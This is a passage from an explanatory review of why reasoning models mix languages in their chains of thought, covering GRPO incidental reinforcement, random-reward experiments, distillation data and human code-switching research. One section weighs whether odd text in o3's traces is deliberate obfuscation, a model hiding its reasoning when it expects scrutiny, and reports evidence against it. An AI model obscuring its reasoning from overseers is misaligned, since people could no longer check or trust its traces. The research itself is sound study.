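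If the benefit on MATH500 is real and was present during training, it would outweigh the penalty for mixing under a language reward like DeepSeek's. That reward would be about 0.043 lower for a trace with 4.28% English, while a 5.6-point increase in the chance of a correct answer would raise the expected accuracy reward by 0.056. But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did about as well in mathematics with a language reward as without one, so it apparently did not need additional mixing to solve the problems.

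## Tokens reinforced by accident

GRPO credits whole traces, so a token can become more likely just because it appeared in rewarded traces, even if it didn't help. This is incidental reinforcement. Unlike a useful language switch, an incidental one doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer, and the model could have succeeded as often by writing the same thing in the prompt's language.

The blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, compares the accidental reinforcement of tokens to an athlete who wins some big games in red socks and then wears red socks to every important game. Unlike the athlete, who could question whether the socks mattered, the training update has no way to check whether a token helped.

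### A neutral word and a useful habit

Suppose a model working on English problems sometimes writes 所以 instead of "so", and the choice doesn't affect whether its answer is correct. It writes 16 traces for one problem, of which eight are correct and four contain 所以. By chance, at least three of the four traces with 所以 will be correct about 28% of the time, and the update will make the word more likely. In another 28% of cases, at most one will be correct, and the update will make the word less likely. In the remaining 43%, two will be correct, and the average advantage of the four traces will be zero.

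These pushes cancel on average, but the word's probability can still drift far from where it started. Suppose each unbalanced problem raises or lowers the log-odds of 所以 by 0.02. After 10,000 such problems, the typical net change is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4. A word that started at 1% could end near 7% in one run and near 0.14% in another. If every push went the same way, 100 problems would produce a change of the same size.

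The pushes do go the same way, on average, when the word tends to accompany something that works. Suppose the model checks its answer in half of its traces, and 所以 mostly appears in the checks:

| Traces | With 所以 | Without 所以 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks its answer | 3 | 5 | 75% |
| Model does not check | 1 | 7 | 25% |

Traces with 所以 now succeed 62.5% of the time ((3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25)/4), compared with 50% for the whole group. With a standard deviation of 0.5, their average advantage is +0.25, so the word becomes more common even though all the benefit comes from checking.

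This growth has a limit. Among traces that check the answer, those with 所以 do no better than those without it, so the update doesn't consistently raise the probability of 所以 relative to "so". If the model learns to check every answer, the share of traces with the word rises from a quarter to three eighths and stops there. Any further rise would require chance or spillover between contexts, which is plausible because a neural network doesn't store each word's probability separately.

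A token has to appear before an update can reinforce it, and sampling at temperature 1 ensures that even very unlikely tokens appear. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut a token's chance from 0.1% to about 0.0001% if it had a single likely alternative. Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 512 traces. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, a token with a one-in-a-million chance at every position would still appear two or three times per step.

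Most of these rare tokens never become common. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* explains that the expected update for a response is proportional to the probability the model already gives it, so unlikely responses get small and infrequent updates. If two responses are equally correct, the more likely one gains more. Accidental reinforcement should therefore favor a language that is already common in the traces, and an isolated Chinese word in English reasoning would need unusual luck, or to appear alongside a useful habit, to spread.

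### Habits that random rewards amplify

Experiments with meaningless rewards give the clearest evidence that training can strengthen a habit without rewarding it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

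Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. With random rewards, the share rose as high as 95.6%. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, so a shift toward code could account for much of the improvement. But random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so they can't have favored code for its accuracy. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, code also became more common at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in prose.

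Shao and colleagues suggest clipping is responsible. With random rewards, every response has an expected advantage of zero, so without clipping the expected update is zero too. Their clipping limit was 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.02. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, and beyond that clipping cancels updates that would raise its probability but not those that would lower it. Likely tokens can therefore become more likely while rare ones are held back.

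To test this, they removed clipping in three ways, and code no longer became reliably more common. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

If this explanation is right, clipping tends to make rare foreign words rarer. It could help English completely replace other languages in traces where it is already common, but it wouldn't cause scattered Chinese words to start appearing in English reasoning.

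Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They calculate that, at typical settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. When they trained the same model on random rewards, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. However, the model's outputs became less varied with clipping and more varied without it.

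Other explanations for the gains from random rewards concern the model rather than the algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of them before. Those gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Another possibility is that strong models benefit because most of what they write is already correct. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

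*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect of random rewards depends heavily on the model. The researchers took two checkpoints from the pretraining of one OLMo 2 model, an early one that had seen mostly web text and a later one that had also seen curated data. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the early checkpoint had written the responses, the later one could rise from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the early one ended no higher than 9.5%. The random rewards alone therefore did not determine the result.

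If a model's earlier training determines which accidentally reinforced tokens spread, models pretrained on a lot of English and Chinese text could repeatedly drift toward those two languages. This could explain why the same languages keep appearing in separately trained models, which otherwise looks like a strong objection to any explanation based on accidents.

These experiments measured accuracy and the use of code, not language. Repeating them with a bilingual model would be a good test of incidental reinforcement. When rewards are random, switching languages cannot raise a trace's average reward, so a consistent rise in mixing could not be due to its usefulness.

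### A habit outside the problems it suits

A habit can also be useful on some problems and incidental on others. An example is the shift from code to prose in Qwen2.5-Math models trained on correct answers, which extended to the Minerva problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* attributes this to interference between problems. After an update on one problem, the change in the log-probability of a response to another problem is approximately

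learning rate × similarity × advantage

where "similarity" measures how far the two responses pull the model's parameters in the same direction. Updates affected other problems more and more as training went on. A style that wins on most of the training problems therefore spreads to problems where it has no advantage.

On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the range of problems it could solve narrowed. The share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

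The same process could explain QwQ-32B-Preview's unhelpful switches to English on the Gaokao problems. English would have spread because it was useful elsewhere, and the switches on these problems would be a side effect.

Shao and colleagues found that code was more accurate than prose on MATH-500 before training, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found the opposite. Different prompts may explain the disagreement, since Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial accuracy depended heavily on the prompt.

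### Odd text in reasoning traces

Some reasoning traces contain text that is hard to read as reasoning in any language. One trace from OpenAI's o3 includes the phrase "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow" and repeats several of these words more than ten times. 1a3orn lists six possible causes of such text and what each would predict. The causes can operate together.

| Proposed cause | How the odd text arises | Prediction |
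|---|---|---|
| New better language | It helps the model reason more efficiently | Removing it hurts accuracy a great deal |
| Spandrels | It happened to accompany good reasoning | Removing it hurts little or not at all |
| Context refresh | Filler interrupts a repetitive line of reasoning | It comes in large chunks, and removing it hurts somewhat |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from readers | It is more common when people are likely to check the trace |
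| Natural drift | Nothing keeps the model's language stable | Penalizing it costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned routines interfere | It is more common on unusual questions |

"Spandrel" is a term from evolutionary biology for a by-product that was not itself selected. In the 所以 example, the word is a spandrel if it becomes more frequent along with a useful habit, and a case of natural drift if its frequency changes at random.

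1a3orn finds deliberate obfuscation unlikely. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's traces on ordinary science puzzles as in normal text, but only 6,943 times as common on alignment puzzles, where the model would have more reason to expect scrutiny. Natural drift seems to be an incomplete explanation, because penalizing nonhuman language appears to reduce accuracy somewhat. 1a3orn also suggests that a word might spread by accident and only later become useful, so a benefit in the finished model would not show why the word spread.

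Language drift was a known problem before reasoning models. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained pairs of agents to negotiate in English over a set of items. When they used reinforcement learning on both agents, the messages diverged from human language, so they kept one agent fixed. In 2019, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela had two agents translate French into German through English and rewarded only the final German translation. The English drifted, and they limited the drift by favoring fluent English and tying it to images.

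A reasoning trace resembles these messages, except that the same model writes and reads it. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* applies the idea to o3, arguing that its style changed because nothing encouraged it to keep writing like a person. The commenter adds that repeating one word several times in a row is hardly efficient.

*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model, gives an explanation close to incidental reinforcement, which a comment on 1a3orn's post quotes. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became less common early in reinforcement learning. It could become more common later, when training reinforced some successful traces that contained it, especially in software engineering tasks. Meta sampled eight traces per problem. Under standard GRPO, the only correct trace in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, so any gibberish in it would be strongly reinforced.

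This account concerns gibberish rather than foreign languages. Unlike gibberish, the Chinese in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces generally makes sense and continues the argument. A model could drift into a second human language and still reason in it, so mixing might reduce accuracy less than gibberish does, and training might discourage it less.

Researchers have also tested whether illegible text contributes to the answer. Jose's 2025 study suggested that it does, because removing unreadable passages lowered accuracy. But its results for DeepSeek-R1 depended on which company hosted the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with a different host. According to nostalgebraist's comparison, both versions used 100 graduate-level science questions with three traces each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible each trace was.

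| Host | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 5 or higher | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.3 | 34.9% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0.5% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

Jose agreed that a faulty setup had contaminated the results. Much of R1's apparent gibberish therefore came from how a company ran the model, and is weak evidence of what training had reinforced. Researchers who count foreign words in traces from hosted models could have the same problem.

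Jose still thinks that strange tokens may help the model in some nonstandard way. In a further test with 100 traces for each of 100 questions, a trace's legibility had very little overall relation to whether its answer was correct. This result doesn't rule out a benefit because, as Jose points out, illegible text could help a little and still be worse than readable reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined whether the trace as a whole affects the model's answer. They cut each trace short at every token, measured how probable the model's final answer was, and averaged the differences between these probabilities and the probability after the full trace. An average near zero means that the model would have given the same answer with little or no reasoning.

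Researchers trained a small Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and short exercises. The score for how much the reasoning trace affected the answer fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On the tasks where the final traces mattered least, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Outcome rewards can sustain entire traces that have almost no effect on the answer, which makes it more plausible that they also sustain useless foreign words.

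However, the score rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Researchers have found much of the language mixing on difficult mathematics problems, where models probably do need their traces. Some words in an essential trace can still be unnecessary, and this measure doesn't identify them.

### Repeated runs and translated words

If accidents cause language mixing, the amount of mixing should change when a training run is repeated with a different random seed. Results outside language mixing support this, including the random-reward runs without clipping and Sullivan and Koller's repeated runs. Li and colleagues' checkpoints come from a single run of Tina-Open-RS1, so they can't show whether mixing would reach 100% again. Mixing in that run kept spreading after single-language traces briefly scored higher, which fits accidental reinforcement, but this evidence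 comes from very few traces.

If accidental reinforcement causes the switch, its direction should vary less than its amount. The small OLMo 2 model moved to English in all five of its training languages, which would be unlikely if every language had the same chance of taking over. But English was already present in its traces, so there was far more English than anything else to reinforce by accident. However, the model's accuracy also rose sharply as it switched, which a neutral change of language would not cause by itself. Chance is a more plausible cause of R1-Zero's occasional mixing, especially since its weak reference penalty did little to discourage stray words.

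The account also predicts that replacing foreign words with translations would not lower accuracy. To test this, researchers could stop a trace just after a switch, translate the foreign words into the prompt's language and let the model continue. As a control, they could replace other words in the same trace with synonyms, in case editing itself lowers accuracy.

Li and colleagues' blocking experiment doesn't test this prediction, because it made the model choose different words rather than translating the words it had already chosen. Blocking or forcing a single switch usually made no difference to the answer. This would happen if the switches were incidental, but also if they were useful and the model could solve the problem either way.

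Even if the translation test succeeds, switching languages may still have helped the model. For example, switching to English might help it think of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the Chinese name might work just as well once the English one is in the trace. To rule this out, researchers would also have to intervene before the switch and see whether the model still finds the inequality in Chinese.

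A rougher test is whether a language reward lowers accuracy, since discouraging a useless habit should not. DeepSeek's reward barely lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy in mathematics, so incidental reinforcement could account for most of the drift there. The smaller version of M-Thinker became much more accurate without its language reward, so English was probably helping it reason.

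## Bilingual examples in distillation and cold-start data

Many reasoning models learn from example traces before reinforcement learning, or instead of it. In distillation, a smaller model learns to predict a stronger model's traces token by token. Developers also use a smaller set of examples, called cold-start data, to give a model a readable style before reinforcement learning. On this account, models mix languages because of the languages in those examples.

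### Copying a switch or choosing between languages

If some of the example traces switch languages partway through, the model can learn to switch too, because fine-tuning moves its predictions toward the frequencies in its examples. If an English word follows one in every 1,000 Chinese tokens in those examples, a model that fits them well will give English an average probability of about 0.1% after a Chinese token. The probability will be higher where the examples usually switch, such as before a technical term.

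Training examples that each stay in one language could also lead to mixing, if some are in English and others in Chinese. A Chinese question would cause no trouble, because Chinese questions in training always had Chinese reasoning. But the model would have learned to write long reasoning only in English and Chinese, so on a French question both languages would compete with the French it learned in pretraining.

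Suppose a model starts reasoning in French and has a 2% chance of switching to English at each new line. Once it switches, it stays in English, because its training examples continue English reasoning in English. After 50 lines, about 64% of its traces will have switched to English (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Copying bilingual examples should therefore make a model switch languages briefly and then switch back, even on Chinese and English questions, while competition should produce lasting switches, mostly on questions in other languages. QwQ-32B-Preview changed language an average of 7.2 times per Chinese problem, which looks more like copying, but Alibaba has not published the examples it used to train the model.

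### Before and after distillation

Wang and colleagues compared three models before and after DeepSeek distilled R1 into them. The table shows their language entropy on the knights-and-knaves puzzles.

| Prompt language | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.43 |
| Arabic | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.51 |
| Hindi | 0.05 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.14 → 0.18 |
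| Japanese | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| Chinese | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| English | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Average | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.23 |

The average rose in all three models. French had the largest mean increase (0.32), followed by Arabic (0.19). The Arabic increase came mostly from the Llama model, and the smallest model showed none. Wang and colleagues suggest that the distillation examples were mostly in English and Chinese, and that the models came to rely on those two languages when reasoning about questions in other languages.

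The results for Chinese and English prompts support this reading. Entropy barely changed for English, and for Chinese it fell by about two thirds in the 32-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues found much the same when they gave Chinese mathematics problems to that model and its starting point. After distillation, the share of tokens outside Chinese fell from 1.42% to 0.24%, and the model wrote about twice as many tokens between switches. The share of problems with at least one switch rose from 14.8% to 21.2%, but the responses were also about twice as long. Distillation seems to have made this model's Chinese reasoning more consistent and its French reasoning less so, as we would expect if clean Chinese and English traces were competing with French.

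However, these pooled entropy scores can't separate French traces that switched partway from traces that were in English throughout. Distillation also taught these models to write long reasoning, which could increase mixing regardless of the examples' languages. A fair control would be to distill on the same traces translated into one language.

Distilled models may also copy language mixing from R1. Li and colleagues found mixing on 23.6% of Chinese problems in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, close to the 21.2% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 27.1% for R1 itself. The two distilled models differ in size and pretraining, so the training examples they share are a natural explanation for their similar rates.

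### What DeepSeek's examples contained

DeepSeek tried to remove language mixing from its cold-start data. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek started with several R1-Zero traces for each of several thousand problems. It kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and one of its filters removed mixed-language traces. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the remaining traces, with an instruction to "translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." Human annotators had already rewritten some traces in a conversational style as examples for the others, and people checked the results.

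Later, DeepSeek sampled about 600,000 reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, which it had already trained with the language consistency reward. It again filtered out mixed-language traces and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. DeepSeek used this collection to fine-tune both R1 and the distilled models. The supplement describes the mathematics and general examples as primarily Chinese and English but doesn't give the proportion of each language. It doesn't mention the languages of the code, science or logic examples.

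These precautions make wholesale copying unlikely. R1 mixed languages on more Chinese problems than R1-Zero in Li and colleagues' test, and it is unlikely to have learned this from R1-Zero's traces if the filters worked well. But the supplement doesn't define a mixed-language trace. A filter that removed only traces with long foreign passages would keep a Chinese trace containing the word "undefined", and R1's switches on Chinese problems were mostly brief. If 1% of the 600,000 traces were mixed examples that the filter missed, 6,000 would remain in the data. The translation step could also have added some if DeepSeek-V3 left technical terms in English when it rewrote English reasoning in Chinese.

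In January 2025, before R1 came out, Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind offered a version of this account for OpenAI's o1. He guessed that o1 switched to Chinese because OpenAI bought expert reasoning data from labeling companies based in China, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI's newest AI model is switching languages to Chinese*. His guess doesn't explain o1's switches to other languages. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI also told reporters that nobody could confirm such claims about a model as opaque as o1, according to Gizmodo.

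### Training only on English traces

In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) gave the s1 models grade-school mathematics problems in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese. The s1 models are Qwen2.5-Instruct models fine-tuned on 1,000 traces written by R1, all in English.

Before this fine-tuning, Qwen replied in the language of the question, even when the prompt included eight worked examples in English. Afterward, it both reasoned and answered mainly in English. A thousand traces were enough to change the language it used, even for questions unlike any in the traces. The model was therefore mixing languages without copying a language switch from its training traces.

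At least 92.5% of the sentences in the s1 traces were entirely in English. Most of the others followed a pattern that Yong and colleagues call quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question and then interprets it. In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fiber and half as much white fiber, and the model has to find the total number of rolls. It quotes 白色の繊維をその半分用いる ("use half as much white fiber"), reasons in English that その refers to the blue fiber, and arrives at three rolls.

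The model probably learned from its English examples to quote a phrase and then reason about it. The trace does this in 68.3% of those examples, and at least half of the quotations come from the question. When the question is in Japanese, a model with this habit puts Japanese into an English trace. So a model can mix two languages without having seen a bilingual example. However, Yong and colleagues did not retrain the model without the quotations, and any English-language discussion of a Japanese question is likely to quote some Japanese.

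The fine-tuning changed the model's default language more than its ability to reason in other languages. When the researchers translated both the opening of the trace ("Okay, let me try to figure this out") and the cue to keep thinking, the largest s1 model used the requested language 96.2% of the time. Its accuracy hardly changed in the seven languages with the most training data, but fell from 80.8% to 75.7% in the other four. When the opening was in Thai, 20.4% of the reasoning was in Chinese and 2.0% in English. The fine-tuning examples were in English, so the Chinese must have come from Qwen's earlier training.

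Training on larger sets of examples may also weaken a model's ability in languages the examples don't include. On Telugu problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 22.4%, compared with 50.8% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 59.6% for the s1 model of the same size. Yong and colleagues attribute the low score to forgetting during training on 800,000 English and Chinese examples. A model that has partly forgotten Telugu may be more likely to switch to English. But forgetting doesn't explain the jump in entropy for French, since the distilled model scored higher on French problems than the instruct model.

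### Training on deliberately mixed traces

In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B reason about Korean questions in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They kept only traces in which Korean made up 5% to 20% of the characters. These traces resemble the quote-and-think pattern, but here the training examples demonstrate it directly.

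They fine-tuned two models on English, Korean or mixed traces and tested them on Korean language and culture, translated competition mathematics and a general exam:

| Model | Language of the examples | Language and culture | Mathematics | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
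| Kanana 1.5 8B | English | 66.2 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B | Korean | 67.2 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B | Mixed | 74.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 |

Mixed examples gave the best score in five of the six comparisons. The mathematics scores are all consistent with a test of 129 problems, and if the test was that size, the exception is a difference of only four problems. The low scores after Korean training may partly reflect worse Korean traces from the teacher, so they don't necessarily mean that the students needed English.

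Son and colleagues report only accuracy, but how often each trained model switched languages would be more useful for explaining why models mix them. Their results do suggest that a model can learn from mixed traces without losing accuracy, so an outcome-only reward would do little to reduce mixing.

Lin and Jurgens did measure switching, and their results are evidence against the idea that models simply imitate the language use in their training examples. They fine-tuned three reasoning models on traces in English or in the prompt's language, on naturally mixed traces from a stronger Qwen model, and on English traces with random steps replaced by translations. None of this fine-tuning changed the models' switching much, even when the traces switched languages.

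All three models had already learned to reason, and the new examples were few. Lin and Jurgens used 1 million tokens for each language and type of example, which would be only about 160 traces at the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics examples. Yet the translation training described earlier used the same number of tokens and, among other changes, raised the odds of a change of language between the prompt and the reasoning by about 45%. This amount of training was therefore enough to affect switching, but examples of switching had little influence on models that had already learned to reason.

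The s1 models had no such habits, which may be why 1,000 traces affected them so strongly. The missing experiment is to train two copies of such a model on traces with the same reasoning, one set with language switches and one without, and count how often each copy switches on new Chinese problems.

### Starting points that already mix

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning increases mixing comes from models that had already learned from R1's traces. DeepSeek tested its language reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the Tina-Open-RS1 checkpoints start from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which mixed languages in a quarter of its traces before reinforcement learning began. These experiments can show that reinforcement learning increases mixing or that a language reward limits it, but not that reinforcement learning creates it.

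The starting rate also affects how fast mixing spreads. By the slope formula given earlier, a second language with the same accuracy advantage would spread about 190 times as fast from a 25% share as from a 0.1% share.

Copying alone doesn't explain the Tina model's starting rate, since the larger distilled models learned from the same collection and never mixed languages on English problems. The smallest model may have learned less reliably which language to use for each question, or the checkpoint test may have used harder problems.

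Some other experiments started from models that had not been distilled. *Logic-RL* trained a Qwen2.5 model that had not learned from R1's traces, and Chinese words still became more common in its English reasoning. Ordinary instruction-tuned models also drifted into English while training on translated arithmetic. The earlier fine-tuning of these models could still have included worked solutions in English or Chinese, so these runs rule out R1's traces as the source but not other worked solutions.

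R1-Zero is the main counterexample because it mixed languages without any fine-tuning examples, whether from cold-start data or distillation. This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the mixing, since the base model also mixed languages, and on more of Li and colleagues' Chinese problems than R1-Zero did.

R1-Zero's base model had also been trained on examples of reasoning. These included the answers from OpenAI's models mentioned earlier, and DeepSeek believes that the mathematics and code in the model's pretraining text contained a large amount of step-by-step reasoning. A model could learn from these much as it would from fine-tuning examples, though less directly.

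The training prompts were another source of English. The template that told R1-Zero to reason before answering was in English, so every Chinese question came with English instructions. This could have encouraged English words in Chinese reasoning, but it can't account for Chinese words in answers to English questions. DeepSeek could test the template's influence by repeating part of the training with it translated into the language of each question.

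## Where people switch languages and where models do

Bilingual people also change languages mid-sentence, and linguists have studied for decades where and why they do it. Li and colleagues argue that QwQ-32B-Preview's switches resemble human ones, and they use this to explain how mixing might help the model reason. But a model trained on human writing could switch like bilingual people simply because it learned from them. To judge the resemblance, we have to ask which kinds of switch a model could have copied.

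### What makes people switch

Grammar limits where bilingual speakers switch languages. In 1980 the linguist Shana Poplack proposed two limits after studying the speech of Puerto Ricans in New York. Speakers don't switch between a word's stem and its ending, so nobody says "eat-iendo", with an English verb and a Spanish suffix. They also switch only where the word order works in both languages. In Carol Myers-Scotton's account, one language, called the matrix language, supplies the word order and grammatical endings, while the other mostly contributes content words.

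Michael Clyne argued that speakers may switch languages after using a word that belongs to both. These words include names and, in a sense, cognates, which have a similar form and meaning in both languages, such as English "problem" and German "Problem". In 2006, Mirjam Broersma and Kees de Bot tested this on recorded conversations and found that switches were more common near such words.

Ease of retrieval also affects which language people use. In a 2009 study by Tamar Gollan and Victor Ferreira, bilinguals who could name pictures in either language tended to choose the language in which the name was easier to find. For exact arithmetic, the easier language may be the one a person learned it in. In a 2001 study, Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin taught Russian–English bilinguals new number facts in one of their languages. The bilinguals were slower to recall exact answers, but not approximate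 ones, when tested in the other language.

People also adjust to who they are talking to. In 2013, David Green and Jubin Abutalebi distinguished three settings: those where people use a single language, those where they use each language with different people, and those where they mix freely with others who know both. In the first two, a speaker has to hold one language back.

### Words that are hard to predict

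*Surprisal Predicts Code-Switching in Chinese-English Bilingual Text* (Calvillo, Fang and colleagues, 2020) is the human study most relevant to Chinese–English models. The researchers collected posts from the forums of Chinese student associations at three American universities, including the sentence 洗衣房在basement ("the laundry room is in the basement"). They asked whether people switch at words with high surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it.

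An English word after Chinese text is always surprising, whatever it means. To remove this effect, the researchers had five bilinguals translate the English parts into Chinese, then measured the surprisal of the Chinese word that the writer could have used. They paired each of 1,476 translated sentences with a grammatically similar sentence that had never contained English, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which sentences had originally contained English.

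A two-standard-deviation increase in surprisal raised the odds of a switch by about 45%, after controls for the word's length, frequency and part of speech and for sentence length. Longer words and longer sentences also made a switch more likely. Entropy, the average surprisal of all possible next words, had no detectable effect, perhaps because writers already know what they mean to say.

Calvillo and colleagues suggest that difficult sentences leave people with less capacity to hold back the other language. In *Codeswitching and predictability of meaning in discourse*, Myslín and Levy (2015) instead propose that switching may draw listeners' attention, because they found that Czech–English bilinguals tended to put less predictable meanings into English. These speakers lived in an English-speaking community and switched from Czech to English 601 times, but from English to Czech only 24 times.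 QwQ-32B-Preview's strong preference for switching into English therefore has a human parallel, and an asymmetry this large can arise without reinforcement learning.

In *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design*, Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2026) tested whether people switch only because the other language is easier at that moment. They also translated the forum sentences fully into English. The English words were 11.2 bits more surprising than ordinary English words, while their Chinese alternatives were only 4.4 bits more surprising than ordinary Chinese words. This is the opposite of what would be expected if ease were the only reason for switching. Recorded conversations from Southeast Asia showed the same pattern. Machine translation may have made the English sentences less natural and inflated the English figure, though two native speakers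 had confirmed that the forum translations were fluent.

They also checked whether people switch languages to find a more precise word. Three Mandarin speakers compared the two versions of 148 sentences, and in more than two thirds of cases the Chinese word was at least as precise as the English one. The speakers often disagreed, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Four patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview

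Li and colleagues sort the model's switches into four patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | "the ratio of相似 triangles" (相似 means "similar") | Greater precision or fewer tokens |
| English technical term | 我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法 ("I remember there's a method called polynomial long division") | Limited capacity to store specialized translations |
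| Stock formula | "wait a minute, 我需要确认一下这个结论" ("I need to double-check this conclusion") | Fine-tuning examples, or self-checking phrases that don't line up across languages |
| Full change when stuck | 或者, "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product" (或者 means "or") | A fresh start, or cues from the other language |

Short phrases are the most common pattern, but Li and colleagues don't count the others. Their best example of switching for precision is "undefined". One Chinese equivalent, 无意义, can also mean "meaningless", and the other, 未定义, can suggest that nobody has defined the thing yet. Precision is a plausible reason to switch for this one word, but the forum data suggest that it rarely explains why people switch, and nobody has checked this for a model.

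Models can also stay in the other language much longer than people do. QwQ-32B-Preview changes language about every 217 tokens on Chinese problems, so it goes into English and back about once every 434 tokens. Since 4.28% of its tokens are outside Chinese, its average stretch of English is about 19 tokens long. The same calculation gives about 5 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and 6 for the later QwQ-32B. People's English stretches averaged 2.06 words in the forum posts and 3.99 in the recorded conversations.

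R1 and QwQ-32B therefore seem to insert English in roughly the way people do, while QwQ-32B-Preview also writes long English passages. These figures are averages, so a few traces that change language completely could account for much of the difference.

### What the CORE corpus adds

Lin and Jurgens call their collection of about 7,000 traces CORE, the Code-Switched Reasoning corpus. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe how each trace used its languages. Software grouped these descriptions by topic, and the researchers sorted the topics by hand into three dimensions: the function of a switch, its form, and its coherence. In a random sample of 100 traces, human evaluation found Gemini's analysis plausible 85% of the time.

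Translating part of the question and quoting it in its original language are both common functions, but neither appears among Li and colleagues' patterns. The difference probably comes from the main language of the trace. QwQ-32B-Preview mostly answered Chinese questions in Chinese, which required no translation, whereas many CORE traces are mainly in English or Chinese when the question is in another language.

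People also do both. They quote others in the original language, and they switch to the language they know better when they can't express something in the other. Linguists call this second behavior compensatory switching.

The taxonomy also has categories for technical terms, conversational phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and the language of the final answer. Two of Li and colleagues' patterns, technical terms and stock formulas, therefore have counterparts in a much larger collection of models and languages. Lin and Jurgens do not report how common each function is.

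In responses to Burmese prompts, an automated judge found that the words models switched to fitted the sentence very smoothly but often had the wrong meaning. A bilingual person who switches to an easier word, by contrast, usually knows what it means. The judge's command of Burmese may partly explain the result, since its fluency ratings agreed only moderately with reference scores even in ten better-resourced languages.

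### Comparing the triggers

The table compares what triggers language switching in people with what researchers have seen in models. "Copied" means a model could have learned the pattern from human text, and "similar pressure" means the pattern could arise again during training or generation.

| Trigger | People | Models | Possible origin | Cause it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or technical term | 62% of switched words on the forums were nouns | "polynomial long division" | Copied, or similar pressure | Pretraining text; internal working language |
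| Name or shared word | More switches nearby | English often appears next to formulas | Copied | Pretraining text |
| Unpredictable word | Switches more likely | Not tested | Copied, or similar pressure | Pretraining text; internal working language |
| Stock phrase | French discourse markers in Swahili conversation | "wait", "Final Answer" | Copied | Example traces; accidental reinforcement |
| Quotation or translation | Original wording, or the stronger language | The question quoted or translated | Copied, or similar pressure | Example traces; useful switches |
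| Difficulty | Return to the first language | Full change to English | Similar pressure | Useful switches; internal working language |
| Company | Language suits the listener | No listener | Likeness fails | Rewards that ignore readability |

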